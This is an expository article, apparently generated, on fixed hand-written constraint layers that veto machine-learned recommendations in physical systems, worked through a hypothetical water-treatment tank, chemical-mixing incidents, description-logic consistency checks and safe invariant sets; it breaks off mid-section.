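# Fixed constraint layers that block machine-learned recommendations in physical systems

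## What a constraint layer does and what it needs to know

A constraint layer checks the actions that a machine-learned model proposes for a physical system, called recommendations, and can block them before a person or a machine carries them out. People write the layer instead of training it. Plants, vehicles, buildings and robots can all use one, because a learned model that performs well on average may still occasionally propose something that wrecks equipment or injures people. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that neural network controllers are often too complex to be given a rigorous guarantee. They recommend splitting the control system into a primary controller that pursues performance and a separate mechanism that enforces safety whatever the primary controller does. They call this run time assurance; other researchers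 use the terms shields, safety filters or guardrails.

### Tank 7

A hypothetical water-treatment works disinfects its water with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. A scheduler trained on years of deliveries, tank levels and consumption recommends where each tanker should unload. When a tanker arrives with 10,000 litres of hypochlorite, the scheduler recommends pumping it into tank 7, which has room and is close to the unloading bay but contains sulfuric acid.

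Mixing sulfuric acid and hypochlorite releases chlorine gas. According to *Key Lessons for Preventing Inadvertent Mixing During Chemical Unloading Operations* (2017), a case study by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the reaction probably forms hypochlorous acid, which decomposes into chlorine and chlorine dioxide, and the heat of the reaction speeds up the decomposition. In the accident it examines, at Atchison, Kansas, in October 2016, a driver connected a tanker of sulfuric acid to the fill line of a hypochlorite tank. About 4,000 gallons of acid ran in, and more than 140 people sought medical attention. At Holly Hill, Florida, in 2015, a driver connected a hypochlorite tanker to a line that fed two tanks of sulfuric acid, so the hypochlorite entered the acid, as it would at tank 7. WorkSafe Queensland's *Chemical reaction exposes worker to toxic gas* describes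 what appears to be the same mistake during water treatment in March 2022, based only on initial enquiries. A person made the error in all three places, but an error by scheduling software would send the same liquid into the same tank.

### From the sensor to the valve

A level transmitter on tank 7 measures only how full the tank is. Its contents are listed in a register, which somebody updated when the acid arrived. The register, the level readings, the delivery note and the piping diagram make up the state estimate, the system's record of the physical situation. The scheduler uses the state estimate to recommend unloading 10,000 litres from bay 2 into tank 7. The constraint layer takes the state estimate and the recommendation, looks up the contents of the tanker and the tank, and checks the pair against a list of chemicals that must not mix. The tanker holds hypochlorite and the tank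 holds acid, a pair on the list, so the layer refuses the recommendation, which is called a veto, and the control system keeps the inlet valve shut. If the pair were harmless, the layer would pass the command on and the valve would open.

An engineer can quickly enter a list of unsafe chemical pairs. The CSB drew one up for the five chemicals that tankers delivered to the Atchison unloading area, and it marks nine of the ten possible pairs as unsafe (the exception is hypochlorite with sodium hydroxide). To apply the list, the layer also needs data on what the tanker carries, what the tank holds, and whether the pipe at bay 2 actually leads to that tank, which are harder to obtain.

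Sites get each of these wrong. In Water UK's *Wrong chemical delivery prevented* (2025), the paperwork for a delivery of sodium hydroxide was correct, but the container on the lorry held hydrochloric acid. An operator compared the two and the transfer did not go ahead. A layer that read only the paperwork would have allowed it. Irish Water's *Inadvertent Mixing of Incompatible Chemicals* (2018) describes a contractor who tried to refill a hypochlorite day tank through an unlabelled pipe in the chlorine dosing room. He assumed from the pipe's position that it served the hypochlorite store, but it belonged to a disused tank of hydrofluorosilicic acid behind the wall, and a small quantity of chlorine escaped. At Atchison, investigators found the sulfuric acid line labelled "hydrochloric acid", left over from an earlier use of the line that ended in 2009. That error would not have affected a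 rule about hypochlorite, but only because both chemicals happen to be acids.

The layer also has to cover every route to the valve. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires that nothing can bypass the safety layer at the moment of execution. Atchison had padlocked caps on its fill lines, but the cap on the hypochlorite line had lost a ring that the padlock needed. It also had a level alarm, which went off at 7:59 that morning. The alarm could only alert people because nobody had configured it to close a valve, and responders didn't shut the truck's discharge valve until about 45 minutes later.

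### Allow, block and unknown

The layer is a function f(s, a) that takes a state estimate s and a proposed action a and returns allow, block or unknown. These values can be defined exactly over all the physical situations consistent with the available evidence: *allow* means the action is safe in every one, *block* means it is unsafe in every one, and *unknown* means it is safe in some and unsafe in others. If the register lists "sulfuric acid" for tank 7, the layer returns block. If the entry is "drained for cleaning, refill not confirmed", the tank may be clean and empty or may hold acid again, so the layer returns unknown.

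Some research uses only two values. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys safeguards for models that learn by trial and error, and defines a safety function that equals 1 if a pair of state and action "is verified safe" and 0 otherwise. A 0 can therefore mean either that the action is known to be dangerous or that the verification could not settle whether it is safe. That is enough to decide whether to open the valve, but not what to do next. The scheduler should look for another tank if the action is known to be dangerous, whereas someone should sample tank 7 if the result is unknown.

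So "unknown" needs a separate policy. Treating it as a block is sensible for unloading, since a parked tanker can usually wait, but for chlorine dosing it can make people ill. In August 2021, a power failure stopped the dosing pumps at a treatment plant in County Wexford while water kept flowing to the public. Unsafe water reached the town of Gorey for four days, according to The Irish Times' *Water treatment incident that left 46 people ill was prolonged* (2022). No constraint layer caused this, but one that stopped the dosing pumps whenever a reading went missing would have the same physical effect.

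Carrying on as before is no better as a general policy. WorkSafe Victoria's *Swimming pool chemical mixing causes toxic gas* describes an automatic dosing system that kept adding hypochlorite and acid to a pipe after an electrical fault had stopped the water in it. The resulting gas injured staff and swimmers. In both cases, either dosing or flow continued without the other. A better policy for lost dosing may therefore be to stop the water too, as an operator did by hand at the Hopes treatment works in Scotland in August 2021. DWQR, the Scottish drinking water regulator, recorded that the day tank there had run empty and that the automatic shutdown for low chlorine was not in operation. However, stopping the water risks a shortage if the reservoir downstream is low. A usable policy has to state, for each action, what the system does on "unknown", for how long, and who gets called.

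None of this helps when the layer can't detect the gap in the evidence. If the register lists hypochlorite for tank 7 but the tank holds acid, the situations the layer checks don't include the real one, so it returns an unqualified "allow".

### What follows a refusal

A veto doesn't specify what the system should do instead, so the system also needs a fallback, such as holding the last setting, shutting down, or handing over to another controller. At the invented works, the fallback might be for the driver to wait for an operator.

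In replacement, the layer substitutes another action, such as a standing procedure that sends hypochlorite to tank 3. Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to choose the substitute, which can be drawn at random from the verified actions or supplied by a failsafe controller. They also describe masking, which lets the learned model choose only from verified actions, so the layer has nothing to refuse.

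Adjustment replaces the proposed action a with the closest permitted one, by minimising dist(a, a′) over all actions a′ that the safety function accepts. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that run time assurance should first ensure safety and then keep the actual input as close as possible to the desired one. This method suits quantities. If the scheduler proposes 10,000 litres for tank 3 and the tank has room for 8,000, the layer can reduce the amount to 8,000. But if the layer rejects tank 7, choosing the nearest number makes no sense, because tanks 6 and 8 may each hold something worse. Krasowski and colleagues note that, in general, a set of discrete actions may have no meaningful distance.

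A bare veto is also safe only if doing nothing is safe. A tanker can wait in the yard, but a quadrotor's motors need a command at every instant. Control researchers commonly treat "no action" as one of the possible actions, which is worth copying because the fallback then goes through the same check as the recommendation. Robots may need more than one response. Kim and colleagues propose a decision gate, which rejects a plan and has the planner make another, and an action gate, which filters motor commands just before execution.

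### Missed hazards and false blocks

A missed hazard is an unsafe recommendation that the layer lets through. A false block is a safe recommendation that the layer blocks. Suppose the scheduler makes 1,000 recommendations in a year and 20 of them are unsafe. The counts below are invented, and they include every "unknown" as a block.

| Layer | Unsafe, refused | Missed hazards | Safe, allowed | False blocks |
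|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 20 | 980 | 0 |
| List of incompatible chemicals | 18 | 2 | 950 | 30 |
| Blocks everything | 20 | 0 | 0 | 980 |

The layer in the bottom row misses no hazards, but it is useless because the works never takes a delivery and runs out of disinfectant. A report that a layer "let nothing dangerous through" is therefore of little use unless it also gives how many safe recommendations the layer blocked. The list in the middle row refuses only about 3% of safe recommendations, yet 30 of its 48 refusals are mistaken because safe recommendations are much more common than unsafe ones. Operators who find that most refusals are mistaken have a reason to switch the layer off.

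Methods that come with a proof allow false blocks so that they miss no hazards. The verification that Krasowski and colleagues describe computes an over-approximation of where an action could lead, which is a set of states that includes every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. It accepts the action only if every state in the set is safe and has a safe continuation. This test rejects some safe actions, but it also rejects every unsafe one as long as the model behind the calculation covers everything the real system can do.

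### Four kinds of layer, and what "non-learned" excludes

Limit lists and rules compare a recommendation with fixed thresholds or forbidden combinations, as the list of incompatible chemicals does. Ontology checks add the recommendation to a formal description of the plant, which includes axioms such as "no tank holds both an acid and a hypochlorite". They then use description logic to test whether all the statements can be true together. Shields and barrier functions use a model of how the system changes over time to permit only actions that leave the system able to stay within its limits. Backup controllers, as in the Simplex architecture, take over from the learned controller while there is still time to keep the system safe.

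Because a constraint layer is non-learned, the term excludes trained models that can veto a plan. Examples are a language model that reads a robot's plan and approves or rejects it, and a learned world model that predicts the plan's outcome. Kim and colleagues report that such checks degrade when conditions differ from those of training, and that language-model judges are vulnerable to hallucination and manipulation. The term also excludes safety training of the scheduler itself, because that training adds no separate check between a bad recommendation and the valve.

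A fixed layer is attractive partly because, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, engineers can verify it without examining the inner workings of the primary controller, and they need not repeat the work each time that controller changes. However, the layer covers only what its designers thought to specify. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a filter that enforces physical limits cannot detect that a particular handover of a knife is dangerous.

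In a mixed case, a fixed rule takes as input the output of a learned perception model. Suppose a camera and a trained classifier identify the load of each tanker. If the classifier misclassifies one hypochlorite tanker in a hundred as an acid tanker, even a flawless rule will let that tanker unload into tank 7. Because the rule depends on a learned state estimate, any guarantee for the whole system is only as good as the classifier. A barrier function can also depend on a learned component, since designers sometimes learn from data how large a disturbance the system must withstand.

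### What each kind of evidence can show

A safety proof applies to a real system only while its assumptions hold. Krasowski and colleagues show that a system which starts in a verified state always has a sequence of verified actions that keeps it safe to the end of the episode. Their framework assumes that the state is fully observable, to within a known precision, and that the model covers the behaviour of the real system. At the invented works, the assumption about observation fails when somebody forgets to update the register. Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantee is void when a real system deviates significantly from its model.

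Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, adjustment and masking on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor, and replacement did best on average across five learning algorithms. That is a reason to try replacement first on similar control problems. The ranking may or may not carry over to an unloading bay, where there are only a handful of tanks to choose from and a wrong choice can't be undone.

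An operating record is evidence only about the conditions met so far. The fill lines at Atchison had been in the same arrangement since 1996, with the acid and hypochlorite connections 18 inches apart, and the CSB identified no earlier incident from a wrong connection. That changed when a ring was missing from a cap and a driver connected to the first unlocked line he saw. Even if conditions never change, 1,000 independent deliveries without an accident exclude, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, there is still a 5% chance of 1,000 deliveries without an accident (0.997 to the power 1,000).

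A report on a single accident can show that identical couplings, missing pipe markers and an operator who went back indoors too early were together enough to produce a chlorine cloud, but not how often that combination does so. The CSB also searched federal transport records and found eight unloading incidents between January 2014 and June 2017 in which incompatible chemicals mixed and reacted, with 44 injuries. Hoses were often connected to the wrong tank, but most of these errors combined compatible materials and ended in an overfilled tank. These figures can't be converted to a rate without a count of all deliveries. They also don't cover refusals that worked, because a transfer that never starts, like the one Water UK described, may not be recorded in an accident database.

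## What a logical consistency check can prove

A plain list of incompatible chemicals is checked by matching words. If the list has an entry for "acid" but the register lists the contents of tank 7 as "sulfuric solution", the check finds no match and the valve opens. In an ontology check, engineers write general statements once, such as "sulfuric solution is an acid", and a program called a reasoner deduces what follows for each tank and delivery. Engineers usually write these statements in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which is based on an expressive description logic (Baader, Borgwardt and colleagues, *Concrete Domains Meet Expressive Cardinality Restrictions in Description Logics*, 2025).

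Tobies (2001), in *Complexity Results and Practical Algorithms for Logics in Knowledge Representation*, divides a knowledge base into two parts. The TBox holds general axioms about classes of things and the relations between them, and the ABox holds facts about particular things. For the invented water works, a very small knowledge base might be:

```
TBox:  ∃receives.Hypochlorite ⊑ ∀contains.¬Acid
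ABox:  contains(tank7, batch3)
       Acid(batch3)
```

The expression ∃receives.Hypochlorite stands for everything that receives some hypochlorite, and ∀contains.¬Acid stands for everything that contains no acid, including anything empty. The symbol ⊑ means that every member of the class on its left also belongs to the class on its right. So the axiom means that anything receiving hypochlorite contains no acid.

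A model of a knowledge base is an imaginary plant in which all its axioms and facts are true. The knowledge base is consistent if it has at least one model. To check the scheduler's recommendation, the layer adds two facts to the ABox, receives(tank7, delivery9) and Hypochlorite(delivery9), and runs the reasoner to check whether the knowledge base still has a model. If it doesn't, the layer blocks the delivery.

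### The tableau method on tank 7

A reasoner can't search through every imaginable plant, because there are infinitely many. The tableau method tries to build a single model, starting from the facts and adding whatever they require. Tobies gives four rules for the basic description logic, ALC:

- If x belongs to "C and D", add that x belongs to C and that x belongs to D.
- If x belongs to "C or D", pick one of them, and come back for the other if the choice fails.
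- If x belongs to ∃R.C, add a new individual y that has the relation R to x and belongs to C, unless there already is one.
- If x belongs to ∀R.C and x has the relation R to y, add that y belongs to C.

A clash occurs when an individual belongs to both a class and its negation. If every sequence of choices leads to a clash, no model exists. If some sequence reaches a point where no more rules apply and there is no clash, the statements collected along that sequence describe a model.

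For an axiom C ⊑ D, the check also requires every individual to belong to "not C, or D", so tank 7 must either receive no hypochlorite or contain no acid. The derivation follows.

| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | contains(tank7, batch3) | fact |
| 2 | Acid(batch3) | fact |
| 3 | receives(tank7, delivery9) | recommendation |
| 4 | Hypochlorite(delivery9) | recommendation |
| 5 | tank7 belongs to ∀receives.¬Hypochlorite or to ∀contains.¬Acid | axiom |
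| 6a | tank7 belongs to ∀receives.¬Hypochlorite | one option in line 5 |
| 7a | delivery9 is not Hypochlorite | lines 3 and 6a; clashes with line 4 |
| 6b | tank7 belongs to ∀contains.¬Acid | other option in line 5 |
| 7b | batch3 is not an Acid | lines 1 and 6b; clashes with line 2 |

Both options clash, so the layer vetoes the delivery. Without lines 3 and 4, the option in line 6a causes no clash, because tank 7 isn't receiving anything. The knowledge base was therefore consistent before the recommendation arrived. The table also shows an operator that the layer vetoed the delivery because one axiom and four facts can't all be true.

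### What a veto and a pass mean

Let K be a knowledge base that is consistent on its own, and let r be the facts that describe a recommendation. A correct reasoner reports a contradiction exactly when no model of K makes r true. A veto therefore proves that the recommendation conflicts with K, but it proves that following the recommendation is dangerous only if the axioms and facts in K are right. Unlike a hand-written list of forbidden pairs, the reasoner finds every conflict that follows from K, including one that takes fifty steps to derive and that no engineer had thought of.

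"Correct" here covers three properties, which Tobies proves for the ALC algorithm. It always terminates. It is sound, meaning that if it finishes without a clash, a model exists. It is complete, meaning that if a model exists, some sequence of choices reaches the end without a clash. These definitions concern the answer "consistent", so their practical meaning is easy to get backwards. Completeness is what makes a veto trustworthy, since the algorithm can't report a contradiction where there is none. Soundness is what stops a contradictory recommendation from slipping through. (Writers who define the terms by the contradictions found use them the other way round.)

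Description logic systems usually offer both properties, according to *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016), but not every checker does. *Towards Pattern-based Reasoning for Friendly Ontology Debugging* (Jarrar and Heymans, 2007) describes a checker that looks for nine common patterns of contradictory constraints and explains each in plain language. The paper reports that these patterns cover most contradictions met in practice, but that the checker is not complete. The tool helps people write ontologies, where a missed contradiction may surface later, whereas one missed in a constraint layer could cause a valve to open when it should stay closed.

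A pass proves much less than a veto. It shows only that in at least one possible state of the plant, consistent with all the records, the delivery would break no rule. The plant's actual state may be different. Of the three values allow, block and unknown, a consistency check can identify only block. It can't distinguish allow from unknown, so it lets both through.

### Three gaps that let the acid through

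Suppose the register lists batch 3 as a SulfuricSolution and nobody has written the axiom SulfuricSolution ⊑ Acid. Line 2 then drops out of the derivation, so nothing contradicts line 7b. The reasoner has found a model in which sulfuric solution isn't an acid. Any chemist would reject that model, but nothing in the knowledge base rules it out.

If nobody recorded what tank 7 contains, lines 1 and 2 both disappear, and an imaginary plant in which tank 7 is empty satisfies everything that remains. The delivery passes because description logics make the open-world assumption, under which a fact absent from the ABox is unknown, not false. In Tobies's example of a small family, the ABox doesn't mention whether Peter has children, so the reasoner can derive neither that he is a parent nor that he isn't.

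In the last variant, somebody recorded batch 3 as water. Line 7b gives "batch 3 is not an acid", which is consistent with the record. If we added the axiom that water is not an acid, the record would imply line 7b.

All three variants miss the same hazard, but they need different repairs. An engineer can add the missing axiom once, and it will cover every later batch. A stricter policy or a check for missing data can deal with the unrecorded tank. The false entry needs evidence from outside the register, such as a pH probe reading from the tank, because reasoning over a single wrong record will not expose the error.

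### Disjoint classes

If a pH probe finds acid in tank 7, its reading puts Acid(batch3) back into the ABox, and the layer vetoes the delivery as in the original derivation. But the reasoner would detect that the probe contradicts the register only if the knowledge base also contained a disjointness axiom stating that nothing is both water and an acid. Without that axiom, it would derive that batch 3 is both. OWL allows classes to overlap unless an axiom rules it out, so each omitted disjointness axiom can leave contradictions undetected.

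The importance of these axioms depends on how engineers phrase the safety rule. The axiom for tank 7 contains its own negation and needs no help. A stricter works might prefer a rule that hypochlorite may only join hypochlorite:

```
∃receives.Hypochlorite ⊑ ∀contains.Hypochlorite
```

If tank 7 holds acid, the reasoner uses this rule to derive that batch 3 is both hypochlorite and acid, and the delivery passes. Once an engineer declares the two classes disjoint, the same derivation produces a contradiction. If all the chemicals on site are pairwise disjoint, the stricter rule also stops deliveries to a tank recorded as water, or to a tank of "sulfuric solution" even if nobody has classified it as an acid. It still allows the delivery if the tank's contents are unrecorded or the register wrongly lists them as hypochlorite.

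Declaring two substances disjoint in an ontology doesn't mean they are chemically incompatible. Hypochlorite and sodium hydroxide are the one safe pair on the CSB's list, but an ontology may still need to declare them disjoint because they are different substances.

OWL lets classes overlap unless they are declared disjoint, so a consistency check does not flag a missing declaration. Some other modelling methods assume the opposite. In Object-Role Modeling, which Jarrar and Heymans use, types exclude each other unless they share a supertype, so an omission tends to produce contradictions during design, when somebody is looking for them.

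Too many disjointness axioms cause a different problem. Jarrar and Heymans give an example in which no student can be an employee, but every PhD student is both. The class of PhD students can never have a member, yet the axioms remain consistent because a world without PhD students satisfies them. *Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (2019) calls a TBox with such an impossible class incoherent, and uses "inconsistent" only for a TBox with no model. Suppose the water works declares acid and water disjoint, then defines "acid rinse water" as both. The knowledge base becomes inconsistent when an operator enters the first batch of rinse water, so engineers should test that every class can have members before they put the layer into service.

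### When the facts already disagree

Adding a fact to an inconsistent knowledge base cannot make it consistent, so the layer will veto every recommendation it checks against one. If the register lists batch 3 as water, the pH probe indicates acid, and the two classes are disjoint, the layer will veto a delivery to tank 7. It will also veto a delivery of hypochlorite to tank 3, which already holds hypochlorite.

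The layer therefore has to check that the knowledge base is consistent before adding the recommendation. If this check fails, the layer should raise an alarm about the data and use the fallback the plant has chosen for "unknown". A contradiction that appears after the recommendation is added counts against the recommendation only if the first check passed.

Stopping all deliveries because of one bad reading may be too cautious, and there is a logical way to limit that reading's effect. Haak, Koopmann and colleagues (2026), in *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics*, use repairs, which are the largest subsets of the facts that are consistent with the TBox. In their example, a patient's glucose monitor gives a high reading and a finger-stick test gives a low one. Each repair keeps one reading and drops the other. A doctor can't tell from the repairs which reading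 is right, but both repairs imply that the patient is in a glycaemic crisis.

Haak and colleagues also define a test for whether new facts are "conflict-confining", meaning that they add no new conflict to a knowledge base that already has some. This is equivalent to checking that the new facts are consistent with every repair. At the water works, batch 3 is acid in one repair and water in the other. Hypochlorite for tank 7 conflicts with the acid repair, so the layer blocks it. Hypochlorite for tank 3 is consistent with both repairs, so the layer allows it. The works can keep running on the tanks with reliable data, though the extra checking takes computing time. Haak and colleagues prove that the test is coNP-complete in EL⊥, a small description logic that can express the rule for tank 7, so no known algorithm handles every case in polynomial time.

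The disagreement can come from learned models. Papi, in *Integrating and Reasoning with Data-Induced Information*, describes three medical classifiers and an axiom that pregnant patients are not male. Nothing in their training prevents the classifiers from labelling one patient both male and pregnant. Similarly, a plant that identifies tankers by camera could get "acid" from one classifier and "hypochlorite" from another. A consistency test would expose that error, but it would miss the error if both classifiers named the same wrong chemical.

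### Requiring proof of safety

The layer can also require proof of safety before it allows a delivery, instead of blocking only when it finds a contradiction. Safety here means that the tank contains no acid, and the knowledge base must entail this, which means that it is true in all the knowledge base's models. Tobies shows that a reasoner can test entailment by adding the opposite statement and looking for a contradiction. For tank 3, it would add that the tank contains some acid. If no model remains, the knowledge base entails that tank 3 contains none.

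This policy refuses a tank with no recorded contents, as a cautious operator would, but it also refuses many safe tanks. Suppose the register lists batch 8, which is hypochlorite, in tank 3. Under the open-world assumption, tank 3 might also contain something that nobody recorded, so the reasoner can't prove that it is free of acid. It can prove this only if the knowledge base also states that tank 3 contains nothing except batch 8 and that hypochlorite is disjoint from acid. Someone therefore has to confirm that each entry in the register is complete.

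The layer must test for safety before it adds the recommendation to the knowledge base. Suppose it first adds the statement that tank 7 receives hypochlorite, then checks whether the tank contains acid. The safety axiom says that anything that receives hypochlorite contains no acid. The engineer meant this as a prohibition, but the reasoner applies it as a description of the plant. It therefore derives that tank 7 contains no acid, regardless of what the tank actually holds.

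The table compares the two policies for a delivery of hypochlorite to tank 7, under the original axiom and the assumption that acid is disjoint from both water and hypochlorite.

| Records for tank 7 | Block if inconsistent | Allow only if safety is entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Acid | refuses | refuses |
| Sulfuric solution, with no axiom that it is an acid | allows | refuses |
| No contents recorded | allows | refuses |
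| Water and nothing else, but really acid | allows | allows |
| Hypochlorite, completeness not stated | allows | refuses |
| Hypochlorite and nothing else | allows | allows |
| Contradictory facts, without a prior test | refuses everything | allows everything |

The last row, where the knowledge base contradicts itself, is the best argument for the prior test. Blocking on inconsistency shuts the plant down in this case, which people will notice. Under the entailment policy, every valve can open, because a contradictory knowledge base entails every statement, including that every tank is safe.

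### Missing data as an error

One way to deal with an empty register entry is to demand a full proof. A simpler way is to treat the empty entry as a fault. Databases routinely do this with integrity constraints, which are checks on the data present. These checks rest on a closed-world assumption, under which a fact counts as false if nobody has recorded it and the rules can't derive it.

Kharlamov, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, in *Capturing Industrial Information Models with Ontologies and Constraints*, found that the software in Siemens's manufacturing and power plants needed to report an error when required data was missing, and that OWL 2 did not provide this check. In their standard example, an OWL axiom states that every turbine has a rotor as a part. If an engineer enters a turbine but forgets to enter its rotor, the reasoner reports no error, because the turbine may have a rotor that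 nobody has described.

Limits on numbers caused a similar problem. If somebody enters three rotors for a turbine that can have only two, OWL doesn't reject the entry. It allows two names to refer to the same thing, so the reasoner infers that at least two of the three names refer to the same rotor. Similarly, if a tank could hold at most one batch and both batch 3 and batch 5 were entered for tank 7, the reasoner would infer that they were the same batch. It would find a contradiction only if another axiom implied that they were different.

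Kharlamov and colleagues let engineers mark selected axioms as constraints, which their software translates into rules such as these:

```
hasRotor(x)  ← hasPart(x, y) and Rotor(y)
Violation(x) ← Turbine(x) and not hasRotor(x)
```

The word "not" means that the rules can't derive hasRotor(x) from the data. The remaining axioms, such as "a turbine is a kind of equipment", become rules that only add facts. No set of facts can contradict those rules, so in these models only the constraints can reject bad data.

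A test of the method on anonymised data from 800 real gas turbines, using 121 ordinary axioms and 25 constraints, found 1,582 violations, or about two per turbine on average. The paper doesn't break these down by cause, so the total can't be read as a count of dangerous errors. It does suggest that a constraint layer would rarely allow anything if it vetoed every recommendation while any record was incomplete. A usable layer would check only the constraints that bear on the tank in question.

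SHACL (the Shapes Constraint Language) is a World Wide Web Consortium standard for such checks on data stored as a graph of facts. A SHACL "shape" for the water works could require every tank to have at least one recorded entry under "contains", with "empty" as a possible value. If Tank 7 has no entry, it then fails validation before the consistency check begins, whereas an OWL axiom with the same wording would not flag the missing entry.

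The closed-world assumption is cautious only if the rule requires evidence of safety. A rule that allows hypochlorite into any tank not recorded as holding acid would open the valve on an unrecorded tank, because it treats "no record of acid" as "no acid". Validation and an ontology complement each other, since validation can check that an entry exists and the ontology can derive that the chemical named in it is an acid. However, a tank of acid wrongly recorded as water would pass both checks.

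### How long the answer may take

A guarantee that the reasoner will eventually find every contradiction is of limited use when a valve must respond within a second. Tobies mentions class descriptions in ALC whose length grows polynomially with a number n, but whose models all need at least 2ⁿ − 1 individuals. At n = 30, that is more than a billion. Baader and colleagues note that reasoning in ALC with general axioms in the TBox is complete for exponential time. This means that any correct algorithm takes exponentially many steps on some inputs. OWL 2 DL, the full decidable version of OWL 2, includes ALC, and its consistency problem is harder still. That problem is complete for nondeterministic doubly exponential time, so the known worst-case bounds contain an exponent that itself grows exponentially.

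Everyday inputs are usually far easier than the worst case. Tobies reports that optimised tableau systems handled sizeable problems even in logics with an exponential worst case. But even after a hundred fast answers, nobody can tell how long the next one will take, which is a problem for a constraint layer.

De-Grancey and Audouy's *Towards the Deployment of Knowledge Based Systems in Safety-Critical Systems* describes a Thales assistant that advises aircraft crews, for example when the destination airport becomes unreachable. The assistant doesn't veto a learned model, but it relies on the same kind of check. A reasoner called HermiT tests whether a description of the current flight (the ABox) is consistent with a description of aviation (the TBox). Before testing, the developers cut a published aviation ontology from 34,576 axioms to 5,989. They ran each test at least 100 times against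 a limit of 1,000 milliseconds. The answers were correct and the same on every run, but the times varied widely for every task except simple queries, and some runs exceeded the limit. De-Grancey and Audouy call this unacceptable for now. They add that hand-made tests can't cover every ABox that might arise in flight, which is a problem for correctness as well as speed.

One remedy is to write the ontology in a smaller language. OWL 2 has three restricted versions, or profiles, called EL, QL and RL, in which a reasoner can test consistency in polynomial time. The rule for tank 7 fits into EL if the engineer rewrites it as a ban on the combination:

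```
∃receives.Hypochlorite ⊓ ∃contains.Acid ⊑ ⊥
```

Here ⊓ means "and", and ⊥ is the class with no members. The rule means the same as before, but it doesn't fit into QL. Haak and colleagues note that in DL-Lite, the logic QL is based on, every minimal conflict involves two facts. The conflict at tank 7 needs all four. To use QL, the works would need another program to compute labels such as "acid tank" and "hypochlorite receiver" in advance, and the proof wouldn't cover errors in that program.

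Kharlamov and colleagues combined part of the RL profile with their constraints. They validated the turbine data, about 25,000 facts, in 2 seconds on a laptop. On simulated manufacturing data with more than a million facts, constraint checking and queries took up to 87 seconds. That delay is acceptable on a tanker but too long for a robot arm. Even a polynomial-time check takes longer as the register grows, so to meet a deadline, engineers have to cap the register's size and measure the running time on the actual hardware.

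The water works could also do the reasoning in advance. With 12 tanks and five chemicals, there are 60 combinations, which the reasoner can check each time the register changes. The valve controller then only has to look up the result in a table. If there are too many possible actions to list, the layer needs a time limit for each check. A timeout means that the reasoner has found neither a contradiction nor a model, so the result counts as "unknown" and the fallback for that case applies.

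### Quantities and change

Tank 3 has room for 8,000 litres and the tanker carries 10,000. A spreadsheet can easily detect that conflict, but the check is awkward in OWL 2, which has no built-in way to add two values or compare them, such as the free space in a tank and the volume of a delivery. OWL 2 can restrict a single value, such as by defining a nearly full tank as one with less than 2,000 litres of free space.

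Researchers have extended description logics with number comparisons, but some extensions make reasoning undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives a correct answer for every input. Borgwardt, De Bortoli and Koopmann (2024), in *The Precise Complexity of Reasoning in ALC with ω-Admissible Concrete Domains*, give the example of stating that a patient's diastolic blood pressure is lower than the systolic pressure. They prove that reasoning with the ordering of the rational numbers remains complete for exponential time, the same as for ALC with general axioms. Baader and colleagues mention an undecidable case, in which statements can fix the difference between two integers at any chosen amount. Tracking a tank level needs this kind of arithmetic. A practical solution is for ordinary code to calculate whether the delivery fits and give the reasoner the result as a fact. The logical guarantee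 then assumes that fact and doesn't cover the calculation.

Time causes a similar problem, since an ABox describes one moment. Suppose the scheduler plans to drain and rinse tank 7 and then fill it with hypochlorite. A check against the current contents vetoes the filling, although the plan as a whole may be safe. The check can also approve an unsafe plan, which is worse. Suppose tank 8 is empty, and the scheduler recommends sending it acid from bay 1 and hypochlorite from bay 2. Each delivery is consistent with an empty tank. Even if the layer adds both deliveries to the ABox, they don't violate the axiom for tank 7, because it concerns what a tank receives and what it already contains. The layer needs another axiom that forbids a tank to receive both chemicals.

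Extensions of description logic can represent such changes. *Description Logic Knowledge and Action Bases* (2014) treats an action as an update that adds facts to the ABox or deletes them, so unloading would add "tank 8 contains delivery 9". However, the basic mechanism doesn't automatically carry other facts forward, and the paper sets aside the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged. At the works, an update that recorded a delivery to tank 8 but dropped the contents of tank 7 would recreate the problem of the unrecorded tank. *A Temporal Description Logic for Reasoning about Actions and Plans* (2011) introduces time intervals, which can express that one delivery overlaps another. Both approaches can describe a sequence of actions, but keeping a system within its limits over many steps also requires a model of how its levels, pressures and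 speeds change.

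## What can be proved about safety over time

The invented water works also has a storage tank that holds 100 m³. A learned scheduler recommends when to fill it, and water enters at 2 m³ a minute while the inlet valve is open. Once a minute, the constraint layer reads the level and either lets filling continue or signals the valve to close. The valve takes 3 minutes to close, and the engineers assume that water enters at the full rate until it is shut.

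A rule that vetoes filling above 95 m³ leaves a margin, but the tank can still overflow. If the level is exactly 95 m³ at one check, the layer allows another minute of filling. At the next check the level is 97 m³, so the layer orders the valve to close, but another 6 m³ runs in before it closes, bringing the level to 103 m³. Predicting the next reading doesn't prevent this either. A layer that vetoes filling only if the tank would be over 100 m³ a minute later still allows it at 98 m³, and the level ends at 106 m³.

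The threshold has to leave room for all the water that can enter after the last check that allows filling. That is one minute of flow until the next check and three while the valve closes:

```
100 − 2 × (1 + 3) = 92 m³
```

If the layer allows filling at 92 m³, the level is 94 m³ at the next check and exactly 100 m³ when the valve has closed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, give the same reason for looking further ahead than the next state: physical systems have inertia, so it may be too late to correct them by the next state.

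### Safe invariant sets

Hobbs and colleagues call the states within the limits at a given moment the constraint set, and point out that some of them inevitably lead to a violation. A tank at 97 m³ with its valve open is in the constraint set, but the layer cannot stop it from overflowing. A proof therefore needs a smaller set of states from which the system can always stay within its limits.

For the tank, let V be the level, and let c be the minutes of flow still to come if the valve closes as soon as possible. An open valve has c = 3 and a shut one has c = 0. The set is

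```
V + 2c ≤ 100
```

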